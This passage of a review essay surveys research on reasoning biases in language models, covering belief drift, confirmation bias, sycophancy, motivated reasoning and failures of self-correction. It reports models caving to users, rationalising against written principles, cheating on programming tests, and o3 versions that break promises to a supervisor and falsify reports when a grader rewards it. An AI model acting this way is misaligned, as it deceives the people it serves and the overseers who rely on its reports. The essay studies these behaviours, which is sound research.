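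This answers part of the objection. If timid first guesses explained the differences between setups, those with more drift should have forecast at least as well as the rest. A forecaster whose probabilities match the outcomes cannot average a Brier score above 0.25 over many questions, so the worst setups, which scored above that, did not end with well-calibrated probabilities. But the comparison covers only final accuracy. A weak reasoner might drift more and also forecast badly for other reasons, though He and colleagues tried to control for differences between models, instructions and methods. They also found no link between drift and accuracy in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

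They report that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. This doesn't establish the timid explanation, because they measured plain distance from the outcome, and by that measure even the biased reasoner improves, from 0.48 to 0.44, while its Brier score gets worse. A direct test would compare the Brier scores of first and final beliefs on the same questions.

Other evidence suggests that models are not usually underconfident in their first guesses. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* describes studies in which models and people predicted how well they would do on a task. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Haiku were overconfident every time, but Claude Sonnet was underconfident in both studies that included it. Researchers therefore have to check each model for underconfidence.

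### A first opinion shapes the reasoning and its use

The Martingale Score shows that beliefs drift, but not how. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) studied whether a model's first opinion affects the reasoning it writes and how it uses that reasoning to choose an answer. They tested three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, on multiple-choice questions. They defined a model's initial belief as the probability it gave each option before any reasoning, and treated the belief as strong if one option had most of the probability.

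The main analysis covers Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When its initial belief was strong, the model wrote shorter reasoning, discussed its favoured option more and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support its original answer. At the second stage, the quality of the reasoning had less influence on the final answer when the initial belief was strong.

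Much of this could be sensible, because a model that is sure of an easy answer has little to explain, and a strong prior should be harder to shift. But if the model treats its own one-sided text as new evidence, it counts its prior twice. We can't tell from Wan and colleagues' correlations how often that happened.

They came closer to a test by giving one model reasoning that another had written. They chose cases where the text contained enough information to support an answer, but the reader had initially preferred a different one. This table shows how often the reader adopted the answer that the text supported:

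| Questions | Writer | Reader | Strong initial belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Mistral | OLMo2 | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Common sense | OLMo2 | Mistral | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Social situations | Mistral | OLMo2 | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Social situations | OLMo2 | Mistral | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Bayes' rule also predicts that readers with stronger beliefs will switch less. We can't call their resistance a bias without knowing how often the borrowed reasoning was right, because readers should resist bad reasoning. The borrowed reasoning came from small models that made many mistakes.

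Reasoning helped most on questions where first opinions probably had the least influence. It raised Mistral's accuracy on algebra problems from 22% to 34% but lowered its accuracy on common-sense questions from 71% to 69%. Wan and colleagues see this as a sign of confirmation bias, but writing out the work also helps with algebra simply because the problems take several steps.

### First guesses that make a model keep checking

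A first guess can have a different effect in reasoning models, which may reach an answer and then keep doubting it. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. They made each model answer immediately, 64 times per question, to find out what it would guess from the question alone. Then they let it reason normally and measured how far the guesses were from its final answer.

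In one example, R1 had to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Its immediate guess was two. Its reasoning correctly reached three, but then it wrote that it might be making a mistake and started again. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern in letter counting, logic puzzles and competition mathematics. When they split each set of questions in half by the gap between guess and final answer, the reasoning was 21 to 43% longer in the half with larger gaps. Harder questions could also explain the extra length, but the models needed about the same amount of text to reach their first answer in both halves, and the extra text came after that answer.

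Dang and colleagues then intervened on the 14-billion-parameter model in two ways. In one, they deleted the question from the model's input as soon as its reasoning reached an answer. This cut the text after that point by 31 to 54%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, partly because the model got stuck in repetition less often. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 37% to 47%, a gain of three problems.

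Deleting the question removes more than the guess, so the other intervention changed the guess itself by fine-tuning the model, for each of 1,000 words, on 50 differently phrased true or false statements of the letter count. After false statements about the word it was tested on, the model's reasoning averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after false statements about other words. With true statements, the corresponding averages were 412 and 601 tokens. This is good evidence that a wrong first guess causes extra checking, at least in letter counting.

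Some of the checking is reasonable, since two methods that give different answers can't both be right. But an unreliable guess should carry little weight, and R1's immediate guesses were right on only 3% of AIME 2024 problems, against 77% after reasoning. Edwards and Smith found a similar pattern in people, who spend longer on arguments against their beliefs. The models' extra checking mostly wasted text, because they often kept the reasoned answer. A model that checks its work less when the result matches its guess could also miss errors, but Dang and colleagues did not focus on that risk.

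They also tried four existing methods for shortening reasoning. Two retrained the model on short correct solutions, one adjusted its activations as it wrote, and one used a probe to decide when to stop it. All four shortened the text in letter counting, but none removed the influence of the first guess. Originally, reasoning was 31.5% longer in the half with larger gaps. With the four methods, this figure ranged from 26.7% to 46.3%, and two of them increased it. Deleting the question reduced it to 15.2%. The retraining method that did best in letter counting also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 63% to 50%.

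### Clinging and caving in the same model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how a model responds to an adviser that agrees or disagrees with it. They asked Google's small model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. Then they told it that an adviser, another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, agreed or disagreed, or they showed no answer from the adviser. The adviser was fictitious, so they could set its accuracy and opinion. They showed Gemma its first answer in some trials and hid it in others, a comparison that is impossible with people because they remember what they said.

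Overall, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, those rates were 39% and 85%. Even when the adviser offered no information, seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, measured from the probabilities it gave to the two options.

The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible. Seeing another model's answer should have influenced Gemma more than seeing its own, because another model's answer is new evidence, while its own came from knowledge it still had. In an easy task about even numbers, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed that answer 75% of the time, so it was not simply copying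 what it saw.

The same model overreacted to disagreement. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's changes in confidence after disagreement were on average 2.58 times as large as Bayes' rule justified. Suppose it gives its answer a probability of 0.80 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. A change 2.58 times as large would lower it to about 0.37, and the model would switch. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. After agreement, its changes were only about 1.1 times as large as justified.

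Even when Gemma could see its first answer, it overreacted to criticism by a factor of about two, after allowing for the boost in confidence from seeing that answer. The two errors largely cancelled out, leaving its confidence only 0.09 too high on average. A researcher who tested only this condition, the closest to an ordinary chat, might have concluded that the model weighed criticism fairly well.

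Kumaran and colleagues argue that this isn't strictly confirmation bias, because Gemma didn't give extra weight to advice that agreed with it. They could test this properly only with the answer hidden, because when the answer was visible and the advice agreed with it, Gemma's confidence was already near its maximum. They found the same attachment to visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the overreaction in GPT-4o. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that stubbornness and caving are separate problems, so an engineer who reduces one may not change the other.

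### When "Are you sure?" helps

When models give in to criticism, the criticism often contains no argument. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11% of their answers after a plain "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34% after the user asserted something false. OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 18% of trials. Training that rewards agreement is one possible cause of this sycophancy.

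But counting only the right answers a model abandons leaves out the wrong answers it corrects. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both by asking four small open models multiple-choice questions and then replying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens for its reply, it abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy barely changed. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% but corrected 43%, and its accuracy rose from 66% to about 72%.

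Whether a challenge helps depends on how many right answers there are to lose. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, its accuracy rises only if it started below

c ÷ (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is a starting accuracy of 76%. A model with the same revision rates that started at 90% would lose about eight points after the challenge. More accurate models therefore have to abandon a smaller share of their right answers to break even.

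Lee also tried to stop the caving by adding a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's activations. This cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 14% to 1.5%, so the model became less likely to change its answer whether it was right or wrong. The model had to answer without reasoning in this test, and Lee's other results suggest that abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones are easier to separate when a model can reason before answering.

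Tran (2026) found in *Not One Belief* that challenging a model corrected almost none of its wrong answers. Tran asked small and medium-sized models for short factual answers without a list of options, then separated what the user did (ask again, agree or object) from any answer the user supplied. On 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after a second request, asking again corrected two and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75 to 95%. But supplying a plausible wrong answer turned many right answers into wrong ones, so the models were following suggestions more than evaluating them.

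Lee's models chose from a list that always included the right answer, while Tran's had to think of it, which may explain part of the difference between these results. People in the 2-4-6 task also did better when something prompted them to think of the missing alternative. But Lee's models had more room to reason too, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference mattered.

Telling a model not to be swayed has had mixed results. Lee tried one such instruction on Qwen3-4B with short replies, and it made no measurable difference. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that, in some settings, an instruction against sycophancy made models up to 6.5 percentage points less likely to switch from a right answer to the user's wrong belief. But with reasoning turned off, the instruction also made DeepSeek and Doubao replace about a fifth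 of their correct answers with expressions of uncertainty. Letting the models reason reduced that side effect but did not consistently stop them from adopting the user's mistake.

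## Experiments on models that reason toward a wanted conclusion

When a model adopts a user's mistake, it may be treating the user's word as stronger evidence than it is. Training may also have led it to reason toward agreement whatever the evidence. That would be motivated reasoning, but to show it, a researcher has to establish that the model in some sense "wants" to agree.

Researchers can study motivated reasoning in models without settling whether models have desires. They can keep the question and the evidence the same, change only which answer training or the situation favours, and check whether the conclusion and the arguments for it change too. The experiments below differ mainly in what they change.

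### Opposite training, opposite arguments

Howe and Carroll trained five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each on fewer than 240 questions. They rewarded one version for complying with harmful requests, one for choosing a safe option over a risky one, one for choosing the risky option, one for taking a smaller payoff now, and one for waiting for a larger payoff later. Over the ten rounds of training, they tested each version on new questions with a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of the rewarded answer.

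For example, the version trained to prefer immediate payoffs had a constitution that favoured the greatest long-term benefit. In one response, it still recommended the immediate payoff. It misread a principle about being helpful as support for this choice, and played down a principle about creating value with the remark "I may not even need it in a year". That remark would count against any delayed payoff, including those the constitution favoured.

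All five versions followed their constitutions less as training went on, and their justifications became more strained. The safe and risky versions started as the same model and answered the same kind of question, so the subject matter can't explain why they argued in opposite directions.

To measure the strain, Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them also rated 50 responses from the eighth round of the now-or-later experiment. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When they counted 1 and 2 as genuine and the rest as motivated, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The agreement is good, but the only human rater knew the hypothesis. Gemini also misses some clear cases, since it gave the "in a year" response a 1.

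A judge that sees only text also has to infer whether a weak argument comes from a model steering toward an answer or from one that simply argues badly, as small models often do. A useful control could be a constitution that agrees with the training. If the reasoning is just as strained there, training has probably damaged the model's reasoning in general.

The prompt may also have encouraged rationalising, because it asked the model to answer before going through the principles. When Howe and Carroll told the models to follow the constitution from the start, the models complied more often, but compliance still fell over training in most settings. The conflict was also artificial, because nearly every training example rewarded what the constitution later opposed. Howe and Carroll ask whether a dataset with 5% of such examples would have a similar effect. They ran each experiment only once.

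Kunda described how hard it is to tell whether people reach a conclusion because they wish it were true or because they already believe it. That problem also remains here, because ten rounds of rewards for "now" could simply teach a model that "now" is the correct answer.

### A faithful record can still be motivated

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and motivated if that process was biased toward a predetermined conclusion. A model choosing between a payoff now and a larger one later could show any combination:

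| | Unbiased process | Process biased toward "now" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful text | Compares the payoffs and writes down the comparison | Looks only for reasons to choose "now" and writes them down |
| Unfaithful text | Compares the payoffs but writes a different justification | Picks "now" from habit but writes that it compared the payoffs |

Kunda's motivated reasoners, who are sincere but one-sided, belong in the top right. Getting a model to write down its real reasoning would therefore not make the reasoning fair. The written reasoning can also mislead another model that checks it for violations.

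### Signs in a model's activations

We might be able to settle the question from the model's activations if we can't from its text. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a label in the prompt marking the "correct choice", or a ready-made reply that looked like the model's own. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer.

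The ready-made reply caused the most switching, which fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma tended to keep answers that were visibly its own. Models also switched more on common-sense questions than on algebra.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes to identify the motivated responses. For the expert and label hints, they left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen motivated response a higher score than a randomly chosen response of another kind. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored 65 to 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

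They also compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the whole chain of thought and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. On the narrower task of separating motivated responses from aligned ones, probes used before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Probes used after the reasoning did better, though only slightly for the Llama model.

So a probe can partly predict a switch before the reasoning begins, but the model may not have chosen the hinted answer by then. The probe may be detecting uncertainty, since a model that barely knows the answer is more likely to follow any hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes use and whether those features cause the switch. They also found that at the end of the reasoning, probes on the Qwen and Gemma models could identify the hinted option more than 86% of the time, and remained accurate when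 the model had rejected the hint. A probe can therefore detect information that did not determine the model's answer.

The word "motivated" also fits some of these switches poorly. An expert's opinion is evidence, so changing an answer because of it can be reasonable. The reasoning is objectionable when it presents the new answer as the model's own work and doesn't mention the expert.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning rather than the model's activations. The researchers took questions about images that five models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had answered correctly, and added a user's claim that a wrong answer was right. When a model switched to the wrong answer, they replaced its new reasoning with its reasoning from before the claim and let it answer again.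 On mathematics questions, this corrected 79% of the wrong answers. The claim therefore seems to have changed answers largely by changing the reasoning, although a model could also have copied the conclusion from the restored text.

When a single message simply stated the wrong answer, the models adopted it 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% when the user claimed authority and 24% when the user expressed strong conviction. This pattern is hard to explain as a response to evidence, because a reasoner who treated the user's word as evidence should normally move further for an authority than for someone who gives no credentials. The models may have read the plain statement as part of the question.

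### Models with a political side

People often reason toward their political party's conclusions, so researchers have tested whether models do the same. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models. The original experiments involved 8,558 people. In one of the original experiments, people read about an energy law. Telling them they would have to justify their party affiliation pushed their opinions toward their party's position, but telling them they would have to justify their opinions did not.

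The models did not reproduce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues ranked the experimental conditions by average support, once for people and once for each model, and measured the correlation between the rankings (1 means identical, about 0 means unrelated). Each model's average correlation across the studies it completed was between −0.08 and 0.42. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be compared in all four studies, and most of the ten are now old. The models' opinions also matched their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's opinions did.

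A failure to copy human bias doesn't show that a model is impartial, since these models had no party to defend.

Giving models political or demographic personas has had mixed results. Pate and colleagues mention a 2025 paper by Saloni Dash and colleagues, *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, which gave models traits such as political affiliation and gender. But when Pate and colleagues gave some of their models demographic personas in one of the four experiments, they still did not find the human pattern. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models left-leaning and right-leaning personas polarised which messages they endorsed, especially when the messages used persuasion techniques.

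A model told to play a partisan is only following instructions, so it is more revealing to tell the model who is asking without giving it a role. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) did this with six models and 30 politically divisive survey questions. The models' answers depended on which side the asker seemed to be on, and a partisan cue shifted them about 13 times as far as the most influential of three neutral descriptions of the asker (an ordinary American, a student and a retiree).

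### What users want to hear

Sycophancy counts as motivated reasoning when a model argues for a view because the user holds it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more considerations supporting their view than opposing it. Newer models were no better, and the small upward trend since 2024 was not statistically significant.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who sent five messages and adapted to the replies. In one scenario type, the user wants the model to say that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and keeps insisting without new evidence. Another model judged each conversation. Across 390 scenarios, the share of conversations with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. The most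 common failure was giving in to pressure from the user, and 94% of failures came after the first reply. These rates describe difficult conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that another model had failed.

An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failures from 27% to 3% and Gemini's from 64% to 7%. It did not seem to make the models stubborn, since the judge never found one refusing to revise its view when the user gave good evidence, with or without the instruction. But it did make them colder, and Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42% in a separate set of 110 scenarios about acknowledging users' feelings and choices.

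The size of this improvement suggests that models often agree by default, and can stop when someone tells them what matters. Howe and Carroll's models, by contrast, increasingly ignored written principles, but their training had rewarded little except behaviour that went against those principles.

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the responses that raters prefer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this by testing three small open models after each training stage. They tested whether the models abandoned right answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and flattered users who asked for advice. After fine-tuning on example responses, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy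 score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

A model can therefore learn to agree by imitating agreeable text, without any reward for pleasing a rater. Rewards still matter in some cases. One model's largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning after preference training. Yang and colleagues also point out that commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Those models had gone through preference training and may have passed on its effects.

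### What the grader wants

A model that agrees out of habit and one that is trying to earn approval can give the same answers, but only the second should change its answers if it comes to believe that the grader wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

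They changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop. One copy of a model read that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops. Another copy read the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behave. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

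gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share using comprehensions when users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with other coding habits and with OpenAI's leadership and European law as other rivals to the grader. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training progressed. The gap changed much less when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, so a general increase in responsiveness to invented documents does not fully explain the result.

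They also tested a preference with moral weight. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

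The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing did not make it less honest than usual. The 9% figure suggests that it would keep its word mainly when it thought honesty would score well. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

This separates wanting from believing better than Howe and Carroll's experiment, because the documents changed what would earn a reward without changing which answer was true. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right party. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. However, the evidence about o3 comes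 from one training run of an older model and mostly from short programming tasks. OpenAI's released models also go through safety training.

Siding with the grader does not always involve motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense. In one run that the researchers picked as an illustration, the late version recalled that leadership wanted honesty and decided to finish the task anyway. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and then broke the promise without trying to convince itself that this was right. Howe and Carroll's prompt had told the model to work through a list of principles, so the model had to explain them away to give the trained answer, but nothing in the promise task required such an explanation.

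## Experiments on self-criticism and on stating a rival's case

A model that argues toward a rewarded conclusion does less damage if a person, another model or the model itself can spot the bad argument. Mathematics is a good subject for testing this skill, because people rarely disagree about whether one step follows from another. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) made 1,001 solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, so a grader who checks only the final answer will miss the flaws. They started with correct solutions to school and competition problems and damaged each in one of four ways: removing a necessary fact from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or having a model replace the working with circular claims that the answer had to be what it was.

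Nine reasoning models and 195 American adults marked solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the reasoning had no flaws. Any lower mark for a flawed solution counted as catching the flaw. Both groups also solved the original problems and marked two kinds of control.

| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the original problem | at least 94% | 81% |
| Give full marks to a sound solution | at least 90% | 83% |
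| Catch flawed reasoning that ends in a wrong answer | at least 97% | 80% |
| Catch flawed reasoning that ends in a right answer | 25% to 83% | 75% |

In the last row, OpenAI's o1, from 2024, caught 25% of the flaws and GPT-5 caught 52%. Gemini 3.1 Pro (79%) and Claude Fable 5 (83%) did better than people.

The table overstates how well people did compared with the models, for two reasons. People marked solutions only to grade-school problems, while the models also marked solutions to harder problems, on which the models did worse. People were also stricter in general, marking down 17% of the sound solutions. A fairer measure is the share of flawed solutions a grader marks down minus the share of sound ones. This difference is 58 percentage points for people, at most 48 for GPT-5 and at least 73 for Claude Fable 5, so GPT-5, the older model, still does worse than people, while Claude Fable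 5 does clearly better.

People did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step, and all nine models also did poorly on them. A missing step is the most debatable of the four flaws, because a reader can often fill the gap and mathematicians skip steps all the time. The marking instructions mentioned logical leaps, but none of their six worked examples included one.

Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained specifically to score each step of a solution. One of these, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 94% of flawed solutions with a wrong answer but only 68% of those with a right one. The way developers label the training examples may cause this. They often have a strong model continue from a given step and record how often it reaches the right answer. If that model corrects a flaw in the step as it continues, the step still gets a good label.

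### How a right answer hides a flaw

To find out why the models missed so many flaws, Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the models' written reasoning. The models often solved the problem themselves, confirmed that the answer matched, and then overlooked the flaw or invented an excuse for it. When the answer was wrong, the excuses largely disappeared.

In one case, a solution derived Jeff's 20 trucks from a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. The error is partly understandable, because the solution does mention that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 in total. This correctly checks the answer but does not show how to find it.

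This is the weakest part of the evidence. Human labels agreed with the classifier's about three quarters of the time, and for the commercial models the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning. Scientists also disagree about how much a model's written reasoning reveals. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares it to mumbling. His laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.

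Sun and colleagues therefore examined the activations of four open models. For each model, they trained a probe on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed solutions that it had rejected. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B distinguished sound from flawed 89% of the time on new solutions of the same two kinds. The probe's accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

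They conclude that a right answer corrupts the model's internal representation of the reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the soundness of the reasoning, because the verdict was correct in every training example. It would then fail whenever the verdict was wrong. A second probe is more informative because its training included flawed solutions that the model had judged correct. It also did little better than chance on such solutions, which suggests that the model's internal representation did not encode the flaw, at least in a form that a simple probe can read.

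The last experiment tested cause and effect by patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers took flawed solutions that had the right final answer and that a model had judged correct, and made copies in which the answer was one too high. They ran the model on a copy and recorded its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original solution but substituted the recorded activations, so the text still showed the right answer while the activations there came from a wrong one. The model's verdict flipped from correct to incorrect in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Its written reasoning also contained fewer excuses and more rejections.

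So the right answer caused many of the errors. But a wrong answer is a good reason to mark a solution down, and the models may have rejected the patched solutions for that reason alone. The experiment doesn't show that they would notice the flaw if they saw no answer. Hiding the answer would test this.

A right answer is normally good evidence of sound working, so a teacher with a lot of homework to mark might reasonably check such a solution less carefully. But these graders were told to judge the reasoning itself. The models weren't saving effort either, since they wrote more when marking these flawed solutions than when solving problems, whereas people spent less time marking than solving. Sun and colleagues suspect that the models learned to trust right answers from training that rewards them, but they did not compare models with different training.

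### Mistakes in a model's own text

The graders in that experiment marked other people's work. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that the language models of the time could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. Jhaveri and colleagues did give their models outside feedback on competition mathematics.

Huang's result left open whether models lacked the skill to find errors or failed to use it on their own output. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in a model's own output or in text from someone else. Most models corrected the error far more often when it came from someone else, a difference Tsui calls a blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average blind spot at 64.5%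 across fourteen open models. For two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 52.5% and 41.4%.

An error that a researcher inserts is not really the model's own, even if it appears in the model's reply. Tsui therefore also tested models on errors they had made themselves, in mathematics and in factual answers, and found that they often had the knowledge to catch these too.

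Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which would bring an average of 64.5% down to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently find the errors but seldom checked for them. On grade-school problems, they wrote such words nearly three times as often after someone else's error as after one in their own text. Tsui attributes this to training on too few examples of writers correcting themselves.

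This may not be a safe remedy, because the blind spot concerns only text that contains an error, and a model that reconsiders everything may also abandon right answers, as Lee found with "Are you sure?". *Spectral Origins* adds that several training methods improve self-correction, but that none of this work explains why writing something makes a model less able to find the errors in it.

People have a similar weakness. In the 2016 experiment by Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, many people rejected their own arguments when they thought someone else had written them. These studies didn't test people and models on the same errors, so we can't compare the sizes of the two effects. The resemblance does suggest that showing a model its draft as another author's work would help. Kumaran and colleagues found something like this with Gemma, which was no longer biased toward its first answer when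 they attributed that answer to another model.

### Preferring one's own work

A model can also identify weaknesses in its own work and still rate it too highly. Developers increasingly use models to judge other models' answers, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an early test of this practice from 2023. Strong models' judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, but tended to favour the models' own answers.

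In 2024, Koki Wataoka and colleagues suggested that model judges favor their own writing because it is familiar. The judges they tested gave higher marks to text that was easier for them to predict, whether or not they had written it. If familiarity is the reason, hiding the author's name would do little to reduce the preference, and a second model with similar training would make a poor independent judge.

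Scientists show a similar preference. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 language models read the background and central puzzle of recent papers and propose hypotheses. Then 6,749 of the papers' authors rated the hypotheses proposed for their own paper. The more an idea resembled their own hypothesis, the more willing they were to adopt it. They rated ideas close to their own as less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true.

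Some of this preference is reasonable, since the authors had studied the question and usually had data relevant to their hypothesis. The ratings can't show how much of the preference came from that evidence and how much from attachment.

### Speaking for the other side

Finding faults in an argument is only part of self-criticism, because a reasoner may check every step without considering what an opponent would say. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test. According to EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test*, it tests whether a person can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do. It measures skill at writing a rival's case, so someone could pass every time without ever letting that case change their mind.

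In *The ideological turing test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran the test in the UK with people who had strong opinions about veganism, COVID-19 vaccines or Brexit. Petrova (2026) describes the procedure in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility*. Each of 600 people wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Other people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people on the side being imitated agreed with it, on average, at least as much as they agreed with reasons written by their own side.

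The pass rates were 54% for vaccines, 64% for Brexit and 71% for veganism. These are better than they look because the pass mark was an average, so many genuine reasons, perhaps about half, must have fallen below it too. But the researchers had also edited the imitations, removing sarcasm and putting everything in the first person, which may have helped them pass. People who passed were less likely to consider their opponents ignorant or immoral, but those who reported more discussion with opponents did no better. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a similar result for American voters.

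Models can produce convincing imitations. In a British study described by 404 Media, researchers had a model answer audience questions from the BBC programme *Question Time* as public figures might, drawing on a dataset of 112 speakers. A representative sample of 948 people rated the imitations as more authentic and coherent than the speakers' real answers. According to PsyPost, this held even when people saw the two answers side by side. But the raters were members of the public, who may prefer a polished paragraph to a politician's spoken reply. A proper ideological Turing test would ask people who hold the view whether the model had put it as they would.

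*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because it compares models with the people they imitate. Models took on the profiles of individual philosophers and scientists and responded to 30 statements about whether science describes reality. This tests whether a model can predict an opponent's opinions, which is necessary for arguing the opponent's case but much easier.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had models argue both for and against their own opinions. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, about 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other on these questions, and an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

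The models won more often when they defended their own opinion. Yet when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the one against the model's opinion as better, especially for clarity and relevance. So the models could write a good case for a view they did not hold. Those cases may have won less often partly because of the judge's own opinions. If the judge had learned much the same moral views as the debaters, it would find the side they believed easier to accept.

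Carro and colleagues also let models choose a side after telling them about a judge who disagreed with the models. The models tended to choose the judge's side. This shows that they were willing to argue for a rival view when it was likely to win, but not whether they had come to think better of it.

### What even-handedness tests measure

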